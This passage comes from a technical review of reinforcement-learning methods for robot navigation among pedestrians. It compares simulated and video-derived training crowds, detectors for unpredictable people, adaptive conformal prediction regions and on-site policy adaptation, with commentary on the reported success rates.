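The next step up is to train among simulated people who follow different rules. Sigal and colleagues did this for three learned policies, randomly choosing either ORCA or the social force model to move each pedestrian. They also added a curriculum, a planned sequence of training conditions. For the first 5,000 episodes, people crossed a circle, and for the next 5,000 they crossed a square, where some stood still. The table gives success rates over 200 test episodes in larger or denser mixed crowds.

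| Training | SARL | LSTM-RL | CADRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA people, circle only | 83% | 56% | 73% |
| ORCA people, curriculum | 80% | 25% | 77% |
| Mixed people, circle only | 84% | 61% | 73% |
| Mixed people, curriculum | 95% | 49% | 74% |

Mixing the pedestrian models made almost no difference by itself. LSTM-RL, a policy that processes people one at a time in order of distance, gained 5 points, which could be due to chance with 200 episodes. SARL gained 12 points from both changes together, which is too much to be explained by the choice of test episodes, but Sigal and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. They suggest that SARL benefited because it accounts for how pedestrians affect one another as well as the robot, so it could use the extra variety. That would also explain why CADRL, which processes each person separately, hardly changed.

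This is a weak test of how the policies handle unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour, because its crowds mixed the same two pedestrian models used in training. For the policies trained on mixed crowds, the main difference from training was the crowd's size and density.

*Improving the Generalization of Unseen Crowd Behaviors* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates varied behaviour without a pedestrian model. Five simulated robots with laser scanners learn to avoid each other in one room, all using the same policy. They would normally end up behaving alike, so the researchers give the policy an extra input, a token $z$ that stands for one of five behaviours. Training then repeats the following steps.

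1. At the start of an episode, each robot draws a token at random and keeps it until the episode ends.
2. The robots drive, each choosing actions from the shared policy given its own token.
3. One small network guesses each robot's token from its state $s$ and action $a$. A second guesses the token from the state alone.
4. Each robot receives a bonus for acting in a way that reveals its token, in addition to its usual reward for progress and safety.
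5. The policy trains on the total reward, and the two guessing networks train on the true tokens.

The bonus is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\log q(z\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q(z\mid s_t),$$

where each $q$ is the probability that a guessing network gives to the true token. If all the robots act alike, both networks can only guess, each $q$ is 0.2, and the bonus is zero. If the action raises the first probability to 0.6, the bonus is $\log 3\approx 1.1$, which the researchers multiply by 0.1 before adding it to the reward. The second term stops the robots from earning the bonus just by going to different places. A robot that always hugs the left wall reveals its token through its position, so both probabilities rise and the bonus stays near zero. To earn it, robots with different tokens have to act differently in the same situation, for example by passing an obstacle on opposite sides.

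Ng and colleagues fixed the robot's token and tested the robot among four pedestrians, running 1,000 episodes for each of six kinds of pedestrian. They compared its policy with the same policy trained without tokens and with a "safe" policy that received an extra reward for keeping away from others.

| Pedestrians in the test | No tokens | Safe policy | Five behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned walkers, each trained separately | 63% | 86% | 87% |
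| Learned walkers who can't sense the robot | 55% | 77% | 85% |
| The same, at 0.5 to 1.5 times normal speed | 59% | 81% | 86% |
| Half-trained walkers | 52% | 67% | 72% |
| Walkers following an ORCA-type rule | 59% | 69% | 78% |
| Social-force walkers | 43% | 61% | 77% |

The last two rows are the best evidence of generalisation, because the other four crowds are controlled by networks trained by much the same method as the robot. Tokens raised success by 19 percentage points among the ORCA-type walkers and 34 among the social-force walkers. In a more realistic simulator with social-force pedestrians, success rose from 40% to 81% in a warehouse and from 37% to 69% in a hospital.

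The policy without tokens is a weak baseline, though. It failed in almost half of its episodes with only four pedestrians in a 20 by 20 m room, which is far less crowded than CrowdNav's. A stronger policy would have had less to gain from tokens. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the six crowds react to the robot, so the table can't show how much the gain depends on whether the crowd reacts.

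Two further experiments support the idea that variety caused the improvement. When Ng and colleagues weakened or removed the bonus, the robots' actions became more alike and the average success rate fell, from 81% with the full bonus to 78% and 70% with two weaker versions and 55% with none. The number of behaviours also mattered. With the same amount of training, 20 behaviours gave an average of only 58%, because the policy practised each one less. With four times as much training, 20 behaviours reached 82%, one point above the result for five. Beyond five, extra behaviours required more training and brought almost no improvement, at least in these crowds.

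### People recorded on video

None of the variety in those experiments came from people. Wang and colleagues took theirs from 44 walking-tour videos filmed in 29 cities, 25 of them for training. Their pipeline turns each 20-second clip of video into a small simulated world. One pretrained network estimates the distance to everything in the picture and the camera's motion. A second marks walkable ground, and the pipeline combines these estimates into an overhead map. Other software detects the pedestrians, tracks them between frames and places each one on the map with a position and velocity.

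The policy's inputs are a map of the robot's surroundings, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people within 10 m, the robot's goal and the previous command. The policy receives no video images, so when the robot turns or leaves the camera's route, the simulator only has to shift and rotate the map and the people's positions, which takes little compute. Training used 6,075 clips with 33.8 hours of video and about 91,000 pedestrian tracks, and took 26 hours on one graphics card.

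The reconstruction has errors. When Wang and colleagues moved the simulated robot along the camera's own path, it collided in 28% of test clips, although the person filming had presumably not walked into anybody. Some of these collisions may be due to the robot's 0.7 by 0.5 m footprint. The simulator also treats as free any ground the camera hadn't yet filmed, and about 15% of the trained robot's path crossed ground the camera never filmed.

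To test whether recorded motion was worth using, the researchers trained the same policy separately in three kinds of crowd. People in the first replayed their recorded paths exactly. Those in the second followed the recorded paths but obeyed the social force model when the robot or another person came near. Those in the third followed Trajectron++, a trajectory predictor trained on the same videos, which also took the robot's movements into account. The table's rows are training crowds and its columns are test crowds.

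| Trained among | Replayed people | Social-force people | Trajectron++ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Social-force people | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| Trajectron++ people | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that replay works because it preserves real speeds, crossings and crowd patterns that a model would smooth away. Another explanation fits the results at least as well. The social-force people followed the same recorded paths but also reacted to the robot and to one another, so a robot trained among them can learn to count on people making way. Replayed people never make way, and among them the robot with social-force training hit somebody in 21.1% of episodes, compared with 4.4% for the robot with replay training. Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a simulator with no recorded motion.

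This explanation also fits the middle column, where the robot trained among social-force people did worse than the robot trained on replay, even in a social-force crowd. It spent about three times as long within 1.2 m of people, which left less room for error. But Trajectron++ people could react too, and training among them did little harm in these tests. They may have reacted only weakly, since the predictor had learned from videos in which most people didn't need to avoid the camera. Training a robot among social-force people who react to each other but ignore the robot would separate the two explanations.

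The researchers then tested the policies on 160 street scenarios in Arena, the independent simulator, with social-force pedestrians who react to the robot. They gave every policy the pedestrians' true positions.

| Policy | Success | Hit a person | Hit a wall | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replayed people | 81.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Trained on Trajectron++ people | 70.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
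| Trained on social-force people | 58.1% | 39.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| HEIGHT | 75.0% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| CrowdSurfer | 42.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| CrowdNav++ | 35.0% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 19.4% |

The replay-trained policy succeeded in 10 more of the 160 episodes than HEIGHT, the best earlier policy, which could be due to chance. Its lead comes entirely from the scenarios with 10 to 14 pedestrians, where it succeeded 74.2% of the time and HEIGHT 53.2%. The published percentages imply that there were 62 of these scenarios, and that HEIGHT did slightly better in the other 98, with 87 successes to 84. Replay training therefore seems to help most in dense crowds, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small number of scenarios.

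CrowdNav++ shows that a policy can score low in a new simulator for reasons unrelated to people. It hit a person less often than any other policy in the table. Most of its failures were timeouts or collisions with walls, and it was originally trained in an open room.

In the real trials, a four-legged robot met people in five scripted encounters, each run twice indoors and twice outdoors. The policy trained on replay succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the one trained on people simulated with Trajectron++ in 15 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. The replay-trained policy failed once, when the robot couldn't get out of an approaching person's path in time. The hardware limited the robot to 0.5 m/s indoors, well below the speeds it used in training, so the failure had little to do with unfamiliar human motion.

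Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of video. Trained on a quarter of it, about eight hours, the policy succeeded in 81.8% of test episodes. Success rose to 88.2% with half of the video and 91.4% with all of it, so the second doubling gained half as much as the first. Collisions with people fell from 13.5% to 5.0% and then to 4.4%. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that more video of the same kind would bring ever smaller gains.

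The training method mattered more than the number of recordings. A network trained only to imitate the camera's movements succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, even with all the video. Reinforcement learning on a quarter of the video did far better, because the robot could leave the recorded route, make mistakes and practise recovering from them.

### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models may have more people in their training data than any of these policies, but few tests show whether that helps them navigate around moving people. Liu and colleagues compared MINav with GNM, the policy trained on six kinds of robot, and with two similar models, ViNT and NoMaD. Without further training, none of the three reached more than 25% of its goals in any of three rooms, while MINav reached between 58% and 100% after two hours of data collection in the same room. The comparison strongly supports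 local training, but it included no pedestrians, so it isn't evidence about human motion.

Li and colleagues tested general vision-language models among moving workers, and the best model reached fewer goals than a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. The gap can't be attributed to human motion alone, because navigating a warehouse is also difficult.

### Inputs that change less than the crowd does

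These approaches all widen the training distribution, but another option is to choose inputs that change little when the crowd changes, so that they stay close to those seen in training. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) applies this to crowd density. Its policy receives a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians, however many are present. Training placed 11 to 16 people in a 3 by 3 m square, and the tests placed up to 21 there, or 2.3 per square metre. On average, 86% of test episodes succeeded without a collision.

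The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs, because training also varied the crowd density. Three of the six test densities were within the training range, so an average over all six would partly reflect performance at familiar densities.

Limiting the input to the nearest people keeps its size constant, but its values still change with crowd density. If people stand at random with density $\rho$, the average distance from one person to the nearest other is $1/(2\sqrt{\rho})$. This comes to 38 cm with 16 people in the square and 33 cm with 21, so a 31% increase in the number of people brings the nearest one only 13% closer. The input still shifts, though less than it would for a policy that adds up the influence of everybody in the room.

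An input limited to the nearest people can hide a change in density from the policy, but the robot also loses information about people farther away, which can make a change in speed more dangerous. Suppose the robot receives the eight nearest people. With 11 people in the square, those eight fill a circle with a radius of about 1.4 m around the robot, and with 21 people the radius shrinks to about 1.0 m. In the 21-person case, a runner at 3 m/s would enter the policy's input only a third of a second before reaching the robot.

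A robot can learn better with less information. When Uppal and colleagues limited their robot's view to obstacles within 2 m, it succeeded in 96% of simulated episodes among fixed obstacles. When they extended the view to 5 m, success fell to 86% and the robot stalled more often, because it had to learn to plan around many more obstacles at once. The 2 m limit was safe only because nothing in the simulator moved, whereas a robot and a person closing at 2 m/s would meet one second after the person came into view.

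Designers can choose inputs this way only for changes they anticipate. An input that stays the same in denser crowds doesn't help a robot that meets people who won't step aside, because the change is in what those people do next.

### The coverage argument

The case for training on more varied human motion rests on an argument about coverage, which has four premises.

1. A policy responds well to a motion if it has had enough practice with motions that call for the same response.
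2. Simulated variety and recordings can provide this practice for nearly all the motion that people will cause where the robot works.
3. Practice with one kind of motion doesn't spoil the response to another.
4. A response that works among the people in training also works among real people.

Therefore, a policy with enough varied training will respond well to nearly all the human motion it meets at work.

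The first premise is about the robot's response, not the human motion, so it is consistent with results from robots that trained without people moving around them. Keeping half a metre from a box is also a good response to a person who moves slowly. But these robots are poor evidence against collecting human motion, because driving around boxes gives no practice in moving out of someone's way.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because rare motions stay rare however much ordinary motion the designers add. A behaviour that occurs on average once in 100,000 independent pedestrian tracks has a 40% chance of being absent from Wang and colleagues' 91,000 tracks. Behaviour that only a robot provokes, such as a child blocking it for fun, is even harder to collect. No amount of walking-tour video will show it, because the videos contain no robots.

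A few examples may not change the policy either. Chen and colleagues use a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, so reaching the goal instead of colliding adds 1.25. Suppose that someone lunges at the robot in 1% of episodes, that a wider berth would always prevent the collision, and that the detour reduces the reward by 0.02 in every episode. Preventing those collisions adds an average of 0.0125 per episode, which is less than the detour takes away, so training will teach the policy not to keep a wider berth, even though the training episodes included lunges.

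Designers don't have to keep motions at their natural frequency. Ng and colleagues, for example, draw each of their five behaviours equally often. If lunges made up 20% of training episodes, the wider berth would gain 0.25 and the policy would learn it. Designers can also raise the collision penalty, which is probably too low in this example anyway. These changes help with rare motions that somebody has thought of. They don't help with motions nobody has thought of, although random variety may happen to produce something that calls for the same response.

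The objection to the third premise is that variety makes a policy timid. A robot that trained with a lunge in every fifth episode will keep far away from everyone, including the 99% of people who never lunge. In the experiments of Sigal and colleagues, the curriculum with only ORCA people cut SARL's collisions from 17% to 7%, but timeouts rose from zero to 13% and the success rate fell slightly. LSTM-RL timed out in 37% of episodes after the same training.

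Other results show that a policy need not be timid. Trained with both mixed people and the curriculum, SARL collided in 4% of episodes and timed out in only 1%. In the tests of Ng and colleagues among social-force walkers, the policy with five behaviours took 2.2 s longer than a direct run, compared with 3.0 s for the policy without tokens and 4.8 s for the safe policy. It also succeeded most often of the three. A policy can vary its caution from person to person if it can tell people apart early enough. If a person who will give way looks the same as one who won't, the policy has to compromise, unless it can learn more from how people respond.

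The objection to the fourth premise applies mainly to recordings, because replayed people don't react. A robot can't learn from them that edging forward makes people stop, or that a sudden swerve startles them. Even so, policies trained among people who don't react have done well among simulated people who do. The replay policy succeeded in 93.4% of episodes among social-force people and had the highest success rate in Arena, and the results of Yao and colleagues are consistent with this. If training can't model people's reactions accurately, it is safer to assume that nobody will give way.

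That reply covers encounters in which the robot can do all the avoiding. Arena's scenarios take place in streets, where people approach head-on, cross, or walk the same way as the robot, and there is usually room to go around them. At a narrow doorway with a steady stream of people, a robot that acts as if no one will give way may wait until the stream ends. In Arena, the replay policy timed out in 3.8% of episodes and the policy trained on social-force people in none. The timeouts might be a sign of this caution, but there were only six. A fair test would put both policies at a doorway where people make room for a robot that moves forward slowly, and measure how long each waits.

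## Recognising unfamiliar motion and adapting to it

A robot that assumes nobody will give way has to be careful with everyone, including the many people who would have stepped aside. If it could tell which people were unusual, it could keep its distance from them and drive normally past everybody else.

If a man walking at 1 m/s stops to film the robot, a detector could mark him as unlike the people in training, and an error monitor could record that he is 1.25 m short of the position the robot predicted 1.25 s earlier. Either signal can make the robot drive more carefully, but neither changes the policy, so the robot will respond to the next man who stops just as it did to this one. Changing the policy takes further learning, usually over many encounters. Papers tend to call all of this adaptation, although some of it takes seconds and some takes hours.

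### Detecting unusual people and scenes

Early methods detected unfamiliar situations by measuring disagreement between neural networks' predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) points out that a single network trained to tell safe situations from unsafe ones may wrongly label a completely new situation safe. To address this, the paper combines bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different random resamples of the data, with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network each time it runs. The resulting predictions agree where the training data determine the answer and tend to vary elsewhere.

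*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) applied the idea to pedestrians. Its networks predict the probability of a collision for each of several short candidate movements, and a simple model estimates how long the robot would then need to reach its goal. If five networks all predict 10% for one movement, but 0, 0, 5, 15 and 30% for another, the average is the same. The wider spread suggests that the second movement leads somewhere unfamiliar, so a cautious robot picks the first. This only works if the networks disagree. If everybody in the training data gave way, all five networks may confidently predict that the next person will too.

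In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues built a detector for individual people. They started from SARL, the policy of Chen and colleagues, and gave each simulated pedestrian a deviation $\rho$. Her velocity at each step is

$$a=(1-\rho)\,a_{\text{ORCA}}+\rho\,a_{\text{random}},$$

so a person with $\rho=0$ is an ordinary ORCA walker, and one with $\rho=0.5$ gives equal weight to ORCA and to chance. Training began with ordinary walkers, and the largest $\rho$ in the crowd rose by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes until it reached 0.5. A small network learned to estimate each person's $\rho$ from her past movements, and the policy received this estimate alongside her position and velocity. The reward then penalised the robot for coming within $\rho+0.2$ metres of her, which is 20 cm for a predictable walker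 and 70 cm for one with $\rho=0.5$.

The detector also gave high values to people who walked straight through the middle of the scene without avoiding anyone. It could therefore flag the phone users whose steady walking keeps prediction errors small.

Pohland and colleagues tested the policy in 100 scenes with up to 20 people. Each person followed ORCA, CADRL (a learned policy) or a straight line. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

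| Version | Success | Episodes with a collision | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 74% | 26% | 153 |
| Noisy people in training | 85% | 13% | 39 |
| Estimate of each person's deviation | 75% | 20% | 84 |
| Wider distance from unpredictable people | 87% | 11% | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from training among noisy people, before the policy had any means of recognising them. The estimate alone made performance worse, and with only 100 scenes, the full method's lead of 2 percentage points over noisy training could easily be due to chance. The benefit of recognition is clearer in the robot's travel times. In the slowest tenth of episodes, the policy with noisy training took 2.11 times the shortest possible time, while the full method took 1.77 times. Pohland and colleagues watched some of the runs and inferred that noisy training alone had made the robot too cautious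 with everybody.

They also tried the full policy on a small robot with a single camera. When people stood still or stopped, which they never did in training, the robot kept further away than it did with the original policy. They didn't test the robot with people who zigzagged, because it processed images too slowly and its camera had a narrow view. They acknowledge that keeping a distance is less useful in tight spaces, where there may not be room.

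An earlier method, by Katyal and colleagues, switches the robot to a slower policy whenever anyone nearby seems unpredictable. The method in *Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, also switches policies, but in response to an unfamiliar situation rather than an unusual person. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try out actions. Here the recordings were 500 simulated episodes in which a robot controlled by ORCA crossed a circle with four people. The policy was trained only on these episodes, so its estimates may be badly wrong in situations they don't cover.

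Their detector learns the probability density $P(s,a)$ of the recorded states and actions, then looks ahead:

$$G(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The term $-\log P$ is large for rare situations. $G$ is therefore the most unfamiliar situation the robot will reach after action $a$, if it does its best to stay on familiar ground afterwards. A gap in the crowd can look ordinary and still get a high $G$ because it leads somewhere the recordings never went. When $G$ passes a threshold, a cautious social-force rule takes over the steering.

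In 500 test episodes with four people, the detector cut collisions from 18% to 5% and raised success from 78% to 92%. Successful journeys took 15.0 s instead of 13.4 s. However, the cautious rule on its own succeeded every time, in 18.4 s. Compared with that rule, the learned policy made the robot faster but less safe in this test, and the detector reduced the loss of safety.

Switching also helps only if the fallback handles the unfamiliar scene better than the learned policy does. The people in Wu and colleagues' tests avoided the robot, which suits a social-force rule. In Yao and colleagues' tests, where people ignored the robot, a robot steered by that kind of rule succeeded in only 16% of episodes. Wu and colleagues also found that their robot often timed out when people stood still in front of it, and they suspect that neither the learned policy nor the fallback could handle this.

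### A radius that grows after each miss

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a predictor has been instead of classifying people. In the standard method, engineers collect past errors and find the radius that would have contained, say, 90% of them. A circle of that radius around the next predicted position then has a 90% probability of containing the person's true position. This holds only if the new errors are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that their order carries no information. The condition fails when a crowd starts to move differently.

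Gibbs and Candès proposed a version that keeps adjusting in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Yao and colleagues apply the idea directly to a radius $r$ in metres:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\gamma\,(\text{miss}_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 if inside, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, a miss adds $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ m to the radius and a hit removes $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ m. One miss adds as much as nine hits remove, so the radius settles where about one prediction in ten misses.

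Suppose predictions for a person are usually 0.2 m off and the radius is also 0.2 m, just enough to cover the error. If the error then jumps to 1.0 m and stays there, the radius has to grow by 0.8 m, which takes nine misses at 9 cm each. At CrowdNav's step of 0.25 s, every circle is too small for 2.25 s. If the person becomes predictable again, the radius needs about 80 hits, or 20 s, to return to 0.2 m.

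With a larger step size, the radius adjusts faster but also changes too much after a single odd movement. With $\gamma=0.2$ the same growth takes five steps, and with $\gamma=0.05$ it takes 18. Yao and colleagues run three radii side by side, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and at each time step pick one at random, favouring those that have recently fitted the errors best. The robot also has to wait five steps, or 1.25 s, before it can score a forecast for five steps ahead.

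In a test on a real robot, a man walked round it in circles, which the predictor handled poorly, and then stood still. His region took about 3 s to shrink to almost nothing. The robot updated about six times a second, so the fastest of the three radii could shrink by at most about 36 cm in that time. A region that had grown to a metre would have taken much longer to shrink.

### How the radius affects the robot's driving

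The policy of Yao and colleagues receives five predicted positions for each person, each with its current radius. A network can ignore an input, though, so they also gave it a reason to use the radii. During training, each person is surrounded by zones that the robot should stay out of. One is centred on her current position and includes 25 cm of comfort space. Two more are centred on her predicted positions one and two steps ahead, and the distance the robot's centre should keep from each of these is

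$$r_{\text{robot}}+r_{\text{person}}+r_t.$$

For a robot with a radius of 0.2 m and a person with a radius of 0.3 m, a conformal radius of 0.1 m makes this distance 0.6 m. Three misses at $\gamma=0.1$ increase it to 0.87 m, so the distance is larger for an erratic walker than for a steady one.

At every step, the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone counts as a cost, and training has to keep the average cost per episode near a set limit. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. It rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. A higher limit makes the robot less cautious. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.2 shortened the average journey from 18.5 to 13.0 s but increased collisions from 2.8% to 6.2%.

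After training, no constraint is active and the network's weights stay fixed, so only the radii adjust to the people around the robot. The quality of the predictor matters surprisingly little. When the researchers replaced their neural predictor with the assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity, success fell from 87.2% to 87.1% among rushing people and rose from 94.1% to 94.5% among groups.

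### Ellipses and the worst episodes

A circle allows for equal error in every direction, but errors in predicting how people walk usually have a direction. If the predictor gets a woman's speed wrong but her course right, its errors lie along her path. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026; a different Li led the warehouse study) replaces the circle with an ellipse. If errors reach 0.4 m along the path and 0.1 m to the side, a circle that contains them covers about 0.50 m². An ellipse with those half-lengths covers about 0.13 m², which leaves the robot more floor to use.

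The method keeps the shape and the size separate. For each person and each number of steps ahead, it adds up the past error vectors $e$ in a matrix,

$$M=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(I+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_je_j^{\top}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of errors so far and $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeated errors in one direction stretch $M$ in that direction. Dividing $M$ by the square root of its determinant, after a small numerical correction, removes the overall size and leaves a shape matrix $S$. The method then measures each new error by

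$$\delta=\sqrt{e^{\top}S^{-1}e},$$

which makes an error along the ellipse's long axis count for less than an equally large error across it. The same growing and shrinking rule as before adjusts a scale $\tau$ to these measured errors. The final region is the ellipse of shape $S$ and scale $\tau$, with an area of $\pi\tau^2$.

The ellipse takes shape slowly because $M$ starts as a circle. With typical errors of 0.4 m along the path and 0.1 m across it, the ellipse is about 1.5 times as long as it is wide after ten errors and 2.3 times after forty, although the errors are 4 times as large along the path as across it. Old errors also keep their full weight, so after a person turns a corner, her ellipse still points partly down the corridor she has left.

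Li and colleagues also changed the training constraint. Yao and colleagues limit the average cost of an episode, while Li and colleagues limit the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. If 95 episodes out of 100 cost 1 and the other five cost 40, the overall average is 2.95, but the conditional value at risk is 40. When this value exceeds a budget of 8, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises, which gives costs more weight in training. The worst episodes affect only this weight, and the policy still learns from ordinary step-by-step costs.

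Li and colleagues trained in the usual room with 20 people, then tested on three kinds of motion absent from training. In the crossing flow, 11 or 12 people walk across the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 m/s. In the merging flow, 10 to 14 people approach from both sides, squeeze into a narrow stretch of the robot's route and continue along it. In the last test, three-quarters of the people speed up partway through the episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. The table gives success rates over 1,250 episodes. The method in the fourth row keeps the tail-risk training but uses circles, and it was tested only in the new conditions.

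| Method | Training conditions | Crossing flow | Merging flow | People speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 64.5% | 16.2% | 32.6% | 48.0% |
| CrowdNav++ | 87.6% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 97.3% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 69.8% |
| Circles with tail-risk training | – | 72.3% | 80.6% | 74.5% |
| Ellipses with tail-risk training | 97.8% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 75.4% |

The method of Yao and colleagues lost 10 points among rushing people in its original tests and between 20 and 28 here. The new method does better in all three crowds but still loses between 13 and 22 points. When people speed up, the robot collides in 24% of episodes, compared with 2% under training conditions. This is partly because the crowds are harder. People in the crossing flow walk almost twice as fast as the robot can drive. Nobody trained a policy in these crowds to show what success rate is possible.

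The ellipses helped mostly where people moved in a common direction. They added 5.4 points in the crossing flow and 4.2 in the merging flow, but only 1.0 when people sped up, which could be due to chance. Tail-risk training showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its largest gain was 4.7 points, when people sped up, and its gain in the crossing flow was 1.7, which could also be due to chance. The ellipse comparison is better controlled because it changes only the ellipses.

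The smaller regions also let the robot drive closer to people. It spent more time than Yao and colleagues' robot in places someone was about to occupy, both under training conditions and in all three new crowds. Li and colleagues attribute this to an objective that prioritises avoiding collisions over keeping its distance from people. They also ran the policy on a small real robot, using an ordinary laptop processor, but do not report a success rate for that robot.

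### What a 90% target guarantees

Li and colleagues checked how often the regions contained the person, against a target of 90%. These are their results for predictions one step ahead in the crossing flow.

| Time into the episode | Circles: coverage | Ellipses: coverage | Circles: average area | Ellipses: average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88.0% | 88.4% | 0.10 m² | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52.3% | 74.0% | 1.07 m² | 0.56 m² |
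| 20 s | 91.4% | 89.7% | 2.06 m² | 0.45 m² |

Ten seconds in, the circles missed the position almost half the time. The ellipses had about half the area and missed it a quarter of the time. By 20 s the circles' coverage had recovered, but they were twice the size. Averaged over all steps, the circles covered 77% of positions and the ellipses 81%.

A temporary failure like the one at 10 s is compatible with what adaptive conformal prediction promises. If a fraction $m$ of $T$ predictions miss, adding up all the changes to the radius gives

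$$m-\alpha=\frac{r_T-r_0}{\gamma T}.$$

The radius can't grow without limit, because misses stop once it exceeds the largest error that occurs. The numerator therefore stays bounded while $T$ grows, and the miss rate approaches $\alpha$. This holds however people move, which makes the result attractive for unmodelled motion. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data.

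In the worked example, the radius grows from 0.2 to 1.01 m in nine steps, and the formula gives a miss rate of 100% for those steps. If the radius is still 1.01 m after 200 steps, the miss rate over the whole period is 14%, and after 2,000 steps it would be 10.4%. A CrowdNav episode lasts at most 200 steps, and many people are in view for far fewer. Yao and colleagues measured coverage of 90 to 92% for their five prediction steps, but this average counts every step equally, so a robot could reach those figures by covering people while they were far away and missing them as they came close.

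*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which introduced the method of running several step sizes at once, also gives bounds for shorter periods. These bounds don't require knowing in advance how fast the distribution will change. They can be read as bounds on coverage only if the chance that the region contains the true outcome changes smoothly with the region's size.

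Li and colleagues' robot lacks even the long-run guarantee, because they clip the radius that the policy receives to at most 1 m. Clipping keeps the input within a range the policy can handle, and a robot surrounded by enormous regions might find no path. But if the prediction errors for a person stay at 1.3 m, the rule sets a radius of 1.3 m, the robot keeps using 1 m, and every prediction misses for as long as she behaves that way. Li and colleagues say that nominal coverage isn't guaranteed after clipping.

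The slow update also seems to have caused some of the misses at 10 s, because clipping can't account for all of them. A circle at the limit covers 3.14 m² and the average was 1.07 m², so at most about a third of the circles were at the limit, while 48% missed. The remaining misses came from circles that could still grow.

### Inferring how a person moves from the robot's own history

A policy can also learn during training to infer what sort of person is nearby. *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages, with a method called Social Dynamics Adaptation (SDA). In the first stage, one network compresses the person's true recent path, supplied by the simulator, into a short list of numbers $z$. The policy learns to act on $z$ and the robot's depth-camera input. In the second stage, the policy stays fixed while another network,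 the adapter, learns to reproduce $z$ from the robot's own recent observations and actions, without access to the true path. On a working robot, the adapter would keep updating $z$ while all the weights stay the same.

The task was to find a simulated person in a building and follow her at a distance of 1 to 2 m for 400 steps. Without access to her position, SDA found her in 91% of episodes, compared with 76% for the standard baseline. It completed the task in 43% of episodes, compared with 40%, but collided more often, in 57% compared with 48%. Scofano and colleagues explain that SDA had more opportunities to hit people because it followed them for longer. When they ended each episode after 400 steps of following, the collision rates were almost equal, at 39% and 38%.

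The adapter can recover only information that has left some trace in the robot's history. When Scofano and colleagues trained it to reproduce the person's distance and direction instead of her path, the robot completed the task in only 3% of episodes. A person's distance can change abruptly when she walks behind a wall, and the robot cannot sense that change.

The robot may not have tracked changes in the person's behaviour closely. Updating $z$ once every 100 steps instead of at every step lowered the share of people found from 91% to 85% but raised the completion rate from 43% to 46%. Scofano and colleagues suggest that fewer updates made the robot steadier. If the robot had depended on noticing each change in the person's motion, using information up to 100 steps old should have hurt its performance more. The tests also contained little unfamiliar motion. The only test that changed the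 person's behaviour made her avoid the robot, and collisions fell to 37%.

### Learning new habits on site

None of the methods described so far changes the policy after the robot is deployed. Further reinforcement learning would change it, but a robot that experiments with its movements among people will sometimes drive into them. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, limit the experiments to movements that an existing policy would plausibly produce.

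Their base is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over a few steps. Different starting numbers can produce quite different actions in the same scene, such as passing a person on the left or on the right. To create this variety, the researchers trained three policies separately by reinforcement learning, recorded 5,000 episodes from each, and trained the diffusion policy to imitate the successful episodes. They then froze the diffusion policy. During online learning, a small extra network chooses the starting numbers, and only this network and the networks that score its choices learn from the new rewards.

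In simulation, robots had 5,000 episodes to learn local rules, such as keeping to one side of people in a corridor. They learned to follow these rules, and their success rate hardly fell during learning. With two common alternatives, learning corrections to the policy's actions and retraining the diffusion policy directly, robots lost much of their success during learning, in some cases temporarily.

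The researchers then repeated the corridor test using a real robot on an empty floor with five virtual pedestrians. The robot learned to keep left or right within 500 episodes. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, an 8 m journey takes at least 16 s, so 500 journeys would take more than two hours. A rival method earned more reward in this test, but its success rate fell substantially while it was learning to keep left.

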